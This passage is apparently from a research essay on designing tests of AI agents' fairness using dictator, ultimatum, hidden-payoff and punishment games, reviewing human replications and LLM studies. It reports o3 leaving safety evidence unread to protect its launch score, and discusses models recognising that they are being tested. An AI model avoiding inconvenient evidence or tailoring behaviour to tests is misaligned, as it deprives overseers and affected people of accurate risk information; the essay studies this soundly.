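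The 10-point threshold is also small for so few runs. If the model's true click rate is 50% in both conditions, two sets of 40 runs will differ by at least 10 points more than 40% of the time by chance. With 80 runs each, this still happens about 24% of the time. Requiring both patterns reduces the risk of a false alarm, and Hua plans to report confidence intervals. Estimates are more precise when the model almost always or almost never clicks. If it clicks in all 40 runs, its true rate of avoidance is probably below about 7%.

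Two details of the plan need clarifying. First, according to the plan, both options have the same expected payoff before the model looks. In the original game, this is true for the other player, who gets 3 on average either way, but the dictator always gets 1 more from option A. Second, the plan contains opposite predictions about how 100 to 150 people will judge informed and uninformed choices. The prediction in one passage is that people will assign less blame for choices made in ignorance, but the formal hypothesis is that they will assign more. Exley and Kessler cite earlier studies in which people judged selfish choices more harshly when the decision-maker knew the consequences.

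### Does the effect require a self-image?

Hua argues that if avoiding information depends on protecting a self-image, a model without a self-image shouldn't avoid information. The human evidence makes that premise doubtful, since over half of the participants in the self/self placebo avoided information that had no bearing on their morality. A model could also produce both of Hua's patterns for reasons unrelated to self-image.

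The agent may be following a norm that depends on what it knows. Many people think it is worse to harm someone knowingly than unknowingly. A model that has learned the rule "don't knowingly harm someone for a small gain" would choose fairly when informed, but the rule wouldn't require it to click. There are also norms about clicking. In *I Didn't Know Either* (Hua, 2025), participants were more likely to seek the information after learning that most others did, and more likely to avoid it after learning that avoidance was common.

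A model that recognizes the game might also copy the published finding that people avoid the information and then choose selfishly. Seeing both patterns would therefore be weak evidence of a self-image.

It is also debatable whether models lack a self-image in the relevant sense. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) describes self-image as a set of beliefs about one's core traits, values, goals and social ties. Developers train models to describe themselves as honest and helpful, and these descriptions may affect their choices whether or not they count as beliefs.

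Hua's premise is more convincing for a one-shot game in a fresh conversation. The two-selves explanation requires a later self that remembers making the choice but not exactly why, and a model that answers once and stops has no later self. An agent that keeps written summaries of its past work comes closer to having one, because its notes may record that it bought from the cheaper supplier but not that it left a report on the supplier unopened.

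If the model shows neither pattern, it may have no self-image to protect, or it may just click on everything. For a test of fairness, the cause matters less than whether the agent still chooses fairly when it can avoid learning about harm to others. An agent that stops doing so is unreliable wherever harm isn't obvious.

### Why a free button is a weak test of a model

Models are trained to gather relevant information before acting and are often instructed to be thorough, so a model may click a free button out of habit rather than concern for the other player. A prompt that asks "Do you want to reveal the payoffs?" can strengthen this habit, because it resembles the layout that cut avoidance in people to 21%. A better prompt offers A, B and the button together as three actions.

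*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) had models choose whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a system in fields such as healthcare and fraud detection. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. The main experiment ran each of 900 combinations five times, varying the field, the probability and severity of a problem, the cost of inspection, and the form of the evidence.

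A smaller experiment with 50 scenarios varied only the consequences of looking. The table shows how often each model inspected the evidence.

| Model | Free | Free, but may delay or cancel the launch | Costs 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 90% | 32% |

The test separates these models only when pressing the button has a cost. Tafveez chose some of the scenarios because they had earlier proved sensitive to how the prompt presented the evidence, so the exact percentages may not apply more widely.

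The middle column shows the result closest to deliberate ignorance. o3 could read the evidence freely, but if it found a problem, it would have to fix it, and the launch could be delayed or cancelled. It left the evidence unread 60% of the time. When Tafveez kept the duty to fix the problem but removed the threat of cancellation, o3 inspected the evidence in 86% of runs. o3 therefore seems to avoid the evidence mostly to protect its score, which makes the avoidance strategic.

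The experiment wasn't designed to test fairness, and its payoffs give even a selfish agent a reason to inspect the evidence. If a hidden problem always caused a failed launch, finding it in time would save the agent 150 points. The evidence would then be worth 105 points to a selfish agent at a 70% chance of a problem, and 15 points at a 10% chance. Inspecting free evidence every time is therefore a weak sign of concern for the people the system could harm. The experiment also had no placebo version without third parties, and no version that gave the model the findings from the start.

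The models' responses to severity are more suggestive. The points at stake were the same for every type of problem, but o3 inspected 15% of the time for negligible problems and 89% for severe ones. Raising the probability of a problem from 10% to 70%, which should matter a lot to an agent trying to maximize points, changed inspection rates by at most 21 percentage points in any model. Harm to others may have partly influenced the decision to inspect. But the severe problems also involved legal exposure, and a negligible problem was unlikely to make a launch fail, so self-interest could also explain the difference.

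#### Looking without acting

An agent can also read about the harm and ignore it, like the selfish agent in the table that always gathers information. Tafveez measured separately whether agents gathered information and whether they acted on it. When the evidence showed that the launch should be stopped, o3 stopped it in 88% of cases, GPT-5.5 in about 94%, and both Claude models in all of them.

Overall rates of stopping after inspection can be misleading. Opus 4.8 inspected most often (96% of the time in the main experiment) but stopped least often after inspecting (53%). It also inspected in most of the scenarios with negligible problems, where stopping was unnecessary. Models that inspect mainly when the danger is severe will stop after a larger share of their inspections.

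The models' explanations revealed little about their motives. A separate model classified the explanations and labeled none of those for skipping the evidence as strategic ignorance. But its coding rules favored the expected-value label whenever an explanation compared costs and benefits, and every prompt supplied numbers to compare. Tafveez also found that explanations often didn't mention changes in the prompt that had altered the decision.

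### A file the agent can leave closed

The hidden-payoff game is easier to disguise inside a longer task, where the agent can learn the hidden payoff by opening a file. Suppose an agent buys ingredients for a small food company, its principal. Supplier A is $1,000 cheaper than supplier B, and the agent can consult a folder of documents before ordering. One document contains test results for a well beside A's factory. The tester randomly assigns half of the runs a version showing contamination that ordering from A would worsen, and the other half a version showing clean water.

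The file's title has to reveal the subject but not the result, because an agent that can't tell what a file is about isn't avoiding the information when it leaves the file closed. The folder should also contain an irrelevant file of the same length and format, such as a report on a disused well, with the order of the files randomised. How often the agent opens the irrelevant file shows how much it reads out of habit.

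The tester then runs three versions of the task.

| Version | What changes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to others | Nearby households drink from the well | Whether the agent looks for harm to third parties |
| Placebo | Only the principal's own staff kitchen uses the well | Whether it looks when only its principal is at risk |
| Full information | Households drink from the well, and the task description includes the test results | What it does when it can't avoid knowing |

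The placebo replaces the agent's own money with its principal's interests. It has no outside victim, but an agent may still feel responsible for the principal's staff. A second placebo could therefore put only the principal's equipment at risk.

Suppose the agent opens the households' report in 35% of runs, the placebo report in 90%, and the irrelevant file about a disused well in 30%. When the households' well is contaminated, the agent chooses supplier B 80% of the time if the task description includes the test result, but only 45% of the time if the result is in a report it can leave closed. The option not to look has reduced fair choices by 35 percentage points, and the agent opens the households' report only slightly more often than the irrelevant file.

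If tool calls are tightly limited, the agent may skip the households' report to save calls for its principal's business, which the tester can check by raising the limit. If the agent then opens nearly everything, it was setting priorities, and the number of calls it will use to read the report measures how much weight it gives the households' interests. If it opens the irrelevant file 95% of the time but the households' report still only 35%, it is avoiding that report in particular. Laziness or indifference wouldn't explain why it reads a useless file more often than a relevant one.

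Obedience can also affect whether an agent opens the report. The agent may leave it closed because its principal asked only about price, or open it because a system prompt requires thorough checks. The instructions should state that the agent may read any file and that the principal has no preference about which ones it reads.

To find out whether the agent uses what it reads, the tester can look at the runs in which the agent opened the report and compare its orders when the report showed contamination with its orders when the report showed clean water. This comparison avoids the selection problem because the result is random and the agent decides to open the file before knowing it. If the agent buys from A equally often in both cases, the report made no difference to its choice.

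The tester can also offer the report again once the order is final. Grossman and Hua note that people often seek out information when it doesn't increase their moral obligation. If an agent leaves the report closed before ordering but opens it afterwards, when the answer can no longer cost its principal $1,000, lack of interest can't explain why it didn't look earlier.

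## Changing the wording and the options while the trade-off stays the same

Each test so far changes one feature of the situation, such as the other player's veto or the price of punishing, and attributes any change in behaviour to that feature. This inference is safe only if the agent's behaviour changes less when a tester rewords the prompt but keeps the payoffs the same. People's behaviour often changes just as much after rewording, so a tester needs to know how much instability is normal before interpreting it in an AI agent.

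### Giving less when taking is possible

In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) ran four versions of the dictator game with students at the University of Maryland. In the first, each player received $5, and the dictator received another $5 and could pass on any part of it. The second version also let the dictator take $1 from the other player, and the third let them take up to $5. The fourth had the same options as the third, but both players had earned their money in a 30-minute job handling mail for a charity.

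| Version | Dictators | Share who gave | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Can take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Can take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Can take up to $5, earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

The first group was small, so the size of the first drop is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 36-point difference runs from about 13 to 59 points.

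Fehr and Schmidt's formula can't produce this drop. A dictator who gives t dollars has 10 − t, and the other player has 5 + t. While the dictator is ahead, their utility is

10 − 5β − (1 − 2β)t

If β is above 0.5, giving raises the dictator's utility until both players have $7.50, so the dictator gives $2.50. If β is below 0.5, the dictator gives nothing, or takes as much as the rules allow if taking is allowed. The option to take should therefore affect only dictators who weren't giving anyway, and the share who give should stay at 71%. Other fixed preferences over money have the same problem. Someone who would rather give $2 than nothing should still prefer that after the experimenter adds the option to take $1, and it is hard to see why they would prefer taking $1 to both.

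List suggests that the options change the social norm. In the give-only version, a dictator who gives nothing is as selfish as the rules permit, in front of an experimenter who has just handed over the money and asked about sharing it. Once taking is possible, giving nothing looks restrained. Dictators might also interpret the option to take as a sign that they are entitled to all the money. Still, many people did not make the most selfish choice, and when both players had earned their money, two thirds of dictators neither gave nor took.

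In an experiment published in 2008, Nicholas Bardsley had already found that dictators give less when they can also take. The dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two. Engel's meta-analysis, the source of the 28% average for dictator giving, found no significant effect of the option to take. Zhang and Ortmann (2014), in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, repeated the analysis and confirmed most of it, but disagreed with how Engel had coded the experiments with a take option and found a large, statistically significant effect. The 28% is therefore a benchmark for games in which the dictator can only give.

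### Measuring the norm in each version

*Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) developed the method that Niszczota and Antoniou used. Participants rate how appropriate a choice is and earn money if their rating matches other people's. Collecting these ratings for each version of a game shows how the norm changes with the options.

Krupka and Weber then assume that a player cares about money and about making an appropriate choice. In its simplest form, the utility of a choice is

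u = m + γN

where m is the player's money, N is the rating of the choice, from −1 to +1, and γ is the weight the player puts on the norm. The other player's payoff doesn't appear. The table applies this to List's first two versions, with γ = 2 and invented ratings.

| Choice | Money kept | Rating, give only | Utility | Rating, can take $1 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give $2.50 | $7.50 | +0.9 | 9.3 | +0.9 | 9.3 |
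| Give nothing | $10 | −0.7 | 8.6 | +0.2 | 10.4 |
| Take $1 | $11 | – | – | −0.8 | 9.4 |

This player gives $2.50 in the first version and nothing in the second, and never takes. Only the rating of giving nothing has changed, while γ and the payoffs of the original choices are the same.

Using real ratings, Krupka and Weber predicted how behaviour changes across several variants of the dictator game, including some that other researchers had run earlier. The weights on money and on the norm were fairly constant across experiments, which makes their explanation more convincing than one that needs a new preference for each result. But this doesn't show that dictators are indifferent to the other player, because people may rate a choice as inappropriate because it leaves that player with little.

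Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in a paper also titled *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, found that dictators, recipients and uninvolved people gave similar ratings, so a tester doesn't need raters in a particular role. But their society does matter. In *When in Rome*, Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022) applied the method to tipping and punctuality, where norms differ between countries, and varied whose ratings participants had to match. A tester should therefore recruit raters who resemble the people the agent will deal with.

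### One verb at a time

Wording can shift human choices even when the options stay the same. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, describe an earlier experiment in which dictators could give either everything or nothing. Its six versions differed only in the verb. When the altruistic option was to "boost" the other player, 5% of people chose it, compared with 29% who made the altruistic choice when the selfish option was to "steal".

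Capraro and colleagues gave GPT-4 these instructions and asked how 1,000 people would choose. It predicted that 36.8% would boost and 55% would refuse to steal. These predictions greatly overestimated altruism, but the direction of the difference was right. GPT-4 also predicted a smaller share of givers in games with an option to take (55.5%) than in standard games (77.4%).

These are GPT-4's forecasts of human behaviour, not choices it made as a player. They still matter for testing models as players, because they show that a model from 2023 had already learned that people give less when they can also take. A newer model that gives less when it can take may be following a norm that depends on the options, or it may be imitating people who follow such a norm.

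### An option to take for language models

*Can Machines Think Like Humans* (Ma, 2026) tests language models in two versions of a game about sharing money. The models, all from 2024, are GPT-4o and open models from four families (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3). In each version, the model and the other player start with equal sums, and the model receives an extra sum. In the "Give" version, the model can pass on any part of the extra sum. In the "Take" version, it can also take money from the other player.

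Most of the models transferred less in the Take version, as people did. But Ma's regressions use the average transfer, which can fall even if every giver keeps giving, because transfers that used to be zero can now be negative. List found, surprisingly, that fewer people gave. To check a model for the same effect, a tester should count the positive transfers in each version.

Ma also kept only the answers in which the model had calculated both players' payoffs correctly. That was 96% of answers for Llama 3.1 70B but only 5% for Qwen 2.5 7B. If models make more mistakes with negative transfers, the filter removes more answers from the Take version, and the remaining answers may not be comparable.

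The models' answers also varied less than people's. Most models usually gave either nothing or half. Among the people in Engel's data, 36% gave nothing, 17% gave half, 5% gave everything and the rest gave amounts in between. When a model usually gives one of two amounts, its average can make it look very unstable. If a new wording makes it switch from nothing to half in 40% of runs, its average gift rises by 20 percentage points, although it is still choosing between the same two amounts.

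Each run also assigned the model a random persona, including an age, an income and a personality type. The same trait could have opposite effects in different models, so persona results from one model are a poor guide to another's. The Gemma and Llama models gave more when the persona had a higher household income, while the Phi and Qwen models gave less. The largest Llama model matched the direction of human results on 10 of 14 factors, and GPT-4o did so on two.

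In one variation, Ma told the models they would meet the stranger after the game, and eight of ten gave more. This detail changes the trade-off as well as the wording, because someone who will meet the recipient can expect thanks or blame. The extra generosity could therefore be strategic. A tester who wants to keep the trade-off fixed should leave such details out.

### Paraphrases, units and labels

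Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, tested smaller changes. They wrote ten neutral paraphrases of a dictator-game prompt by hand and ran each one ten times on each of eight models. They then varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit, one at a time, with eight versions of each. The units included several currencies, litres of water and kilograms of rice.

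Most models usually split the sum evenly. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek's V3 model stayed close to half across all paraphrases, amounts and units, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 mini varied a lot. Gemini gave far more when the unit was written as "BTC" than as "Bitcoin", though both mean the same currency. It also tended to give a larger share of larger sums, whereas people tend to give a smaller share.

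The system prompt had a large effect on some models. Short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" changed little, but the long prompt that DeepSeek uses for its own chatbot made several companies' models more generous. Some of the differences could be measurement error, because the same model that wrote each free-text answer also extracted the amount kept from it.

The label on an option can matter too. Teo added a stage to the public goods game in which a player could pay one token to remove three from another player, and labelled this option "punishment", "deduction", "fees" or "points" in different runs. The table shows the average number of tokens, out of 20, that the Qwen 2.5 models contributed in the last round.

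| Model size (parameters) | Deduction | Fee | Points | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 10.8 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| 7 billion | 13.6 | 16.0 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| 14 billion | 10.3 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 10.7 |
| 32 billion | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 8.0 |

Harsher labels didn't consistently raise or lower contributions, and Teo concludes that cooperation depends on the cost of the sanction, not the connotations of the word. But the results don't rule out an effect of the label. In the 14-billion-parameter model, adding the punishment stage under the name "deduction" lowered contributions by 2.2 tokens, while contributions under different labels differed by up to 4.8. Teo gives no margins of error for these averages, so some of this may be chance. But a tester who compared games with and without punishment, using a different label each time, could easily mistake an effect of the label for an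 effect of the rules.

The next table compares these swings with the human ones. It includes the effect that Polachek and colleagues found in the ultimatum game when they repeated the instruction to respond like a human.

| Change | Player | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an option to take $1 | People | Share who give | 71% to 35% |
| Adding an option to take up to $5 | People | Share who give | 71% to 10% |
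| Changing the verb | People | Share who choose altruistically | 5% to 29% |
| Changing the verb | GPT-4, predicting people | Share who choose altruistically | 37% to 55% |
| Changing the label of a sanction | Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | Average contribution | 30% to 54% |
| Repeating one sentence | Kimi K1.5 | Average offer | Up by 30 points |

The measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but models' choices don't seem to swing much more than people's, and the largest changes in the table are human. Models and people differ more clearly in whether their changes make sense. Most people can explain why stealing is worse than failing to boost someone, but nobody would offer a moral reason for giving away more when the currency is called "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin".

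### When the model knows the game

A model may also respond to wording because some wordings reveal which experiment it is in. Its training data probably includes many descriptions of the dictator game, along with the textbook prediction (give nothing) and the usual human result (give some, often half). A prompt written like an economics exercise might lead the model to repeat the textbook prediction, while one written like a psychology study might lead it to repeat the human result. Neither answer would show how much weight the model gives to the other player's share.

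Some evidence suggests that models recognize these games. In a study by Polachek and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 named the ultimatum game in its written reasoning and recalled the typical human offers. Capraro and colleagues looked for signs that GPT-4 was repeating published results. Its forecasts were no more accurate for frequently cited papers, or for those published before its training data ended. It also predicted that people would give an average of 42.4% in standard dictator games, when they actually gave 30.6%. GPT-4 therefore doesn't seem to have been reciting the results of particular papers, though it could still have relied on general knowledge about dictator games.

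A model can also respond to the type of game without working through its details. In Teo's experiments, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when told the game had no fixed end than when told it would last ten rounds. But announcing the final round made almost no difference, even though a contribution in that round can no longer influence anyone. Teo infers that the model retrieves a level of cooperation it associates with this kind of game. Larger models may behave differently, since Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating in the last round of Affonso's repeated games.

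In Teo's guessing game, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. People guess about 37 on average. The same Qwen model answered 44.44 at every temperature, which is 100 multiplied by two thirds twice. Textbooks use this calculation to explain the game, so the model may have repeated a step from the explanation. An answer that stays the same as the temperature rises is a good reason to check for recitation, though it doesn't prove it.

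#### Knowing that someone is testing

A model that doesn't recognise the game might still notice that someone is testing its fairness. People face the same pressure, as List implies in describing an experimenter who hands over money and asks about sharing. For a language model, a prompt with one decision, two anonymous players and a sum of money is an obvious test.

*Sparks of Rationality* shows that a model can respond strongly to what the tester seems to want. In an illustration of the model's reasoning, it calculates that a gamble is worth taking but declines it because the user wants it to show fear. When the researchers used a prompt to make the small model Qwen3-4B mildly afraid, it never gambled. When they added a pattern for fear directly to its internal activity, the effect was weaker and still depended on how good the gamble was. A fairness prompt that mentions sharing or generosity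 may create the same kind of pressure.

#### Disguising the game

The best way to disguise the game is to make dividing the resource a small part of a larger job. Suppose an agent manages bookings for a research team that shares a microscope with a second team. Each team has 20 hours this month, and 23 more have become free. The agent has to produce a complete schedule that accounts for sample types, cleaning times and staff holidays, and includes who gets the extra hours. The other team has no say, so this is a dictator game with hours instead of dollars. It becomes an ultimatum game if the other team can reject the allocation, in which case a third laboratory gets the extra hours.

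The odd number matters because splitting 23 hours has no familiar answer, while "$10" may lead the agent to recall the gifts reported in published studies. The agent can still split the hours evenly, but it has to work out 11.5. As with any other stake, testers should check that the agent wants the hours by seeing whether it takes them when nobody else needs them.

Disguising the game as a story changes both how easily the agent can recognize it and which customs apply. Laboratories, for example, may have rules about spare microscope time that are unrelated to dividing money between strangers. If the agent gives 45% in the plain dictator game and 20% in the microscope story, either recognition of the game or laboratory customs could explain the difference.

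The tester can separate the effect of knowing the game from the effect of the story by telling the agent, in a random half of the microscope runs, that the decision has the structure of a dictator game. If the average gift rises from 20% to 44% in those runs, knowing the game accounts for nearly all of the difference. If it stays at 20%, the story is the more likely cause. Telling the agent about the game may also make it realise that it is in a test, so the result doesn't separate the effects of knowing the game and knowing about the test.

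The tester should also ask the agent whether the task resembles a published experiment and what people usually do in it, but only after each decision, so that the question can't influence the choice. Models can be agreeable, so some tasks should resemble no experiment, to show how often the agent says yes anyway. It also helps to search the written reasoning for phrases such as "dictator game", though a model may recognise the game without naming it.

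Comparing runs where the agent names the game with runs where it doesn't would be misleading, for the same reason as comparing players who click the button in the hidden-payoff game with players who don't.

A last check is to add to the microscope story that the other team has finished its work and has no use for more hours. An agent that weighs the other team's interests then has no reason to give any hours, while one that is repeating a familiar split may still give half.

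### A set of prompts fixed in advance

A tester who tries several wordings and reports the most striking one can find almost any result. The tester should therefore write all the prompts and the rules for discarding answers before collecting data. Einwiller and colleagues wrote their paraphrases by hand because they doubted that a language model would keep them neutral. It would also be sensible to have people who don't know the study's purpose check that each set of paraphrases describes the same choice.

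A reasonable set might contain five unrelated stories with three paraphrases of each, for 15 wordings in total. Every wording would appear in each of the following five conditions.

| Condition | Change in the microscope story | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Give only | The agent can give away any of the 23 extra hours | Giving without a veto |
| Small option to take | It can also take up to 5 of the other team's 20 hours | Whether a new option reduces giving |
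| Large option to take | It can take up to all 20 | Whether a larger option reduces giving further |
| Veto | The other team can reject the allocation | Response to possible rejection |
| Useless gift | The other team can't use more hours | Whether giving depends on the benefit |

With five answers to each prompt, this takes 375 answers. Paraphrases of one story are likely to produce similar answers, so the 15 wordings provide only five independent observations, one per story. Five stories are enough to detect a large effect, but detecting a small one requires more.

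The tester can then divide the variation in the agent's offers into four parts:

offer = average + payoff effect + wording effect + interaction + noise

The payoff effect is the difference between conditions, averaged over all wordings. The wording effect is the difference between wordings, averaged over all conditions. The interaction is how much the payoff effect depends on the wording. Noise is the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt.

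The next table shows three invented agents in four stories. Each cell lists the average percentage the agent gives when there is no veto, then the average percentage it offers when there is one. The last three rows show how much of the variation between these averages each part explains.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story 1 | 10, 40 | 10, 15 | 10, 40 |
| Story 2 | 15, 45 | 45, 50 | 40, 10 |
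| Story 3 | 5, 35 | 30, 35 | 30, 20 |
| Story 4 | 10, 40 | 25, 30 | 20, 30 |
| Payoff effect | 95% | 4% | 0% |
| Wording effect | 5% | 96% | 0% |
| Interaction | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Agent A responds to the veto similarly in every story. In story 1, agent C has the same 30-point gap as agent A, so a tester who used only that story would think the two agents were identical. But in story 2 agent C's gap has the opposite sign, so it has no general strategy for dealing with a veto. A tester who looked only at agent C's average gap, which is zero, would wrongly conclude that it ignores the veto.

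Agent B responds to the veto, although the story explains 96% of the variation in its offers. It offers only five percentage points more when the other side can refuse, but it does so in every story. Testers should therefore report effects in percentage points as well as shares of the variation, because the shares depend on how different the chosen stories are. A tester could increase the share explained by wording for any agent by adding one story about a rival and another about a friend.

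The tester can also use Krupka and Weber's method to have people rate how acceptable each choice is in every story and condition, then check whether the ratings predict the agent's choices. If the agent gives less where people think giving less is acceptable, its variation follows human norms. If its gifts vary just as much between stories that people rate identically, those norms can't explain the variation.

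### Does instability refute intrinsic fairness?

Few people would count as intrinsically fair if that required giving the same share in every situation. Most of List's dictators gave money in one version of the game, and almost none did in another. These changes follow a pattern that other people understand, so they are poor grounds for concluding that no one gives weight to other people's interests. A dictator can care about a stranger and still think the stranger has a weaker claim to money the dictator earned.

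Sensitivity to meaningless changes in wording is a bigger problem. No plausible norm distinguishes BTC from Bitcoin, so if an agent's generosity depends on which one the prompt uses, its gift in either version is weak evidence of a preference. The agent may still have one, but the tester would have to average its gifts over many wordings to find it.

Stable choices aren't enough to establish intrinsic fairness either, since a fixed rule of dividing everything in half would also explain Claude 3 Haiku's steady even splits.

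A better sign is whether the agent responds to the other party's interests within each wording. Suppose one agent gives 45% of the hours in the microscope story and 15% in another. In both stories, it gives nothing when the other party can't use the gift, and more when the gift does more good. A second agent might give the same 45% and 15% but keep giving them when the gifts are useless. Both agents' averages vary equally with the wording, but only the first agent gives because of what the other party gains.

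## Checking how well the human results replicate

Testers often compare a model's choices with human results, such as the 28% that dictators give away on average or the 44% of players who leave the other player's payoff hidden. A game's wording and options can change these figures a lot, so a tester needs to know whether other researchers have replicated them.

A replication can succeed in one respect and fail in another. People may show the same behaviour but more or less often than before, or they may show it just as often while new evidence undermines the usual explanation for it. To compare the direction of an effect in people and models, a tester only needs the behaviour to recur. To use the human result as a numerical benchmark, the tester also needs the effect to be about the same size. A claim about motives requires the explanation to hold up.

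### Ultimatum and dictator games

The basic ultimatum game result has replicated reliably. Average offers were far above the smallest possible amount both in the experiments Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled and in all 15 small-scale societies Henrich's team studied.

How much people offer depends on the set-up. In Andersen's experiment, where the instructions argued for a low offer, people offered much less than usual, and less still when the stakes were very large. In 2019, Andrea Larney, Amanda Rotella and Pat Barclay pooled experiments on stake size and found that larger stakes had almost no effect on ultimatum offers and slightly reduced dictator gifts. The two findings are compatible if only extreme stakes make much difference.

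Dictator giving also replicates, but its rate varies even between similar designs. The full-information version of the hidden-payoff game is a dictator game with a fair and a selfish option. In the original experiment, 74% of people chose the fair option, compared with 61 to 68% in Exley and Kessler's studies and 55% in the 22 studies that Linh Vu and colleagues pooled for *Ignorance by Choice* (2023). A model that chose the fair option 65% of the time would therefore look more generous than people in the pooled studies but less generous than people in the original experiment.

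Concern for the recipient's share, the usual explanation for dictator giving, only partly explains it. *Reluctant altruism* (Vu and Molho, 2025) describes an experiment in which dictators could either divide $10 or leave with $9, in which case the recipient would never learn that the game existed. Forty percent of dictators left, but almost none did when the recipient wouldn't have known about the game anyway.

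Fehr and Schmidt's formula can't explain why a dictator would pay $1 to leave the game. Leaving with $9 while the recipient has nothing gives a utility of 9 − 9β, and keeping the $10 gives 10 − 10β, which is always larger because β is below 1. Some dictators apparently give because the recipient knows they could, and would pay to keep the recipient from knowing.

### Third-party punishment

Observers punish unfair dictators in many places. Krasnow (2016) cites experiments with adults and children in industrialised and small-scale societies. Henrich and colleagues (2006) reported that in all 15 populations they tested, people punished more as splits became more unequal, although the amount varied substantially.

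Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough (2013) argue in *Do humans really punish altruistically?* that five features of the standard procedure exaggerate altruistic punishment. They designed an experiment without those features.

| Standard procedure | How it could mislead | Changed procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Observers can only punish or do nothing | Any mistake counts as punishment | Observers can also give money |
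| The victim sees the punishment | Observers may punish for their reputation | The victim is absent |
| Observers respond to a list of possible gifts | The list suggests that their answers should vary | Observers respond to one act |
| Observers decide before the dictator acts | People may overestimate how angry they will be | Observers decide afterwards |
| Questions about anger don't separate it from envy | Envy can pass for anger | The questionnaire measures both |

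The participants were 315 students at the University of Miami who believed they were playing with two other people, but a computer made the other players' moves. In the first round, each player had $5, and the dictator took either $4 or nothing from the recipient. The student was either the recipient or an observer. In the second round, with another $5 each, the student could give money to the former dictator, do nothing, or pay to remove money from the former dictator at 25 cents per dollar.

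Of the 65 observers who had watched a stranger lose $4, 11 paid to reduce the dictator's money, and only two removed $4 or more. Of the 61 victims, 21 paid to do so, and 13 removed at least $4. Observers of the unfair dictator reported more envy than observers of the fair one, but no more anger. Another group of observers started the first round with $9, the amount the unfair dictator had at the end of it. They felt less envy, and their punishment wasn't significant either.

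Pedersen and colleagues' conclusion that witnesses did not punish is too strong. Eleven of 65 did, or 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 28%. They mainly tested whether the typical response differed from zero, and witnesses who rewarded the dictator could offset those who punished. They also argue that punishment must remove the whole $4 to deter unfairness. By that standard, the average punishment in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment was also too small, since a dictator who gave nothing still came out ahead. But 17% is far below the 60% who punished in that experiment, so the procedure may greatly affect how many people punish.

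It is less clear which part of the procedure matters. Pedersen and colleagues changed everything at once and acknowledge that they can't separate the effects. Evidence on deciding in advance is mixed. In a 2005 experiment by Armin Falk and colleagues, victims punished more when they reacted to a real act than when they decided in advance. Later experiments varied the observer's starting money and the timing of the decision, and neither affected how much observers punished. The new procedure may also have discouraged punishment, because a second round with new money could feel like a fresh start.

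There is also evidence that some people punish reluctantly. Vu and Molho describe an experiment in which people avoided witnessing unfairness so that they wouldn't be responsible for punishing it. When the researchers made them watch, as everyone must in the standard game, they tended to punish.

Studies using the standard game repeatedly find third-party punishment, but its size differs under other procedures, and researchers disagree about why it happens. Krasnow accepts that observers punish but doubts the popular theory that they do so to keep others contributing to the group.

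#### Imagined anger

Pedersen and colleagues also described the same game to people who only imagined playing it. This comparison is especially relevant to language models, which also play for imaginary money.

| Group | Observers who removed, or said they would remove, at least $4 | Observers' anger, from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Students who played | 3% | 0.5 |
| Online participants who imagined playing | 16% | 1.6 |
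| Students who imagined playing | 6% | 1.4 |

In both imagined versions, observers predicted much more anger than real observers reported. The evidence that they also overestimated their punishment is weaker. The online participants were older than the students and came from a different population, so the closest comparison is between the two student groups, whose punishment figures, 3% and 6%, are too close to tell apart.

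A model that reports strong anger at an unfair split may resemble people imagining the situation more than people in it. This could be because much of the writing that models learn from is about imagined or remembered unfairness. A tester who wants a human benchmark should give people the same hypothetical text, and add a version with real payments to see how much it matters that the stakes are imagined.

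### Hidden payoffs

Many studies have repeated the hidden-payoff game since 2007. Grossman and Hua collected avoidance rates from 14 published articles and found a median of 44%, the same as in the original study. In total, 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) left the payoffs hidden. Researchers have found the behaviour in paper and computer versions, among students and online workers, with and without time pressure, and even when staying ignorant cost money.

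Hiding the payoffs reduces fairness less on average than it did in the original experiment. *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game* reports that selfish choices in that experiment rose from 26% to 63% when the payoffs were hidden, a difference of 37 percentage points. *Ignorance by Choice*, which covers 6,531 participants, reports an average drop in altruistic choices of 15.6 points. A tester who used the original result as a benchmark would expect more than twice the average effect.

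Molho, Soraperra and colleagues published their plan, *Guilt- and Shame-Driven Prosociality Across Societies* (2023), before running their experiment, which makes selective reporting less of a worry. They tested 7,978 people in 20 countries and reported the results in *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries* (2025). The average difference in generosity between full and hidden information was 20 points. According to a briefing by Molho, *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures*, people were less generous with hidden information across all the countries, although the size of the difference varied.

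#### The same game with very different rates

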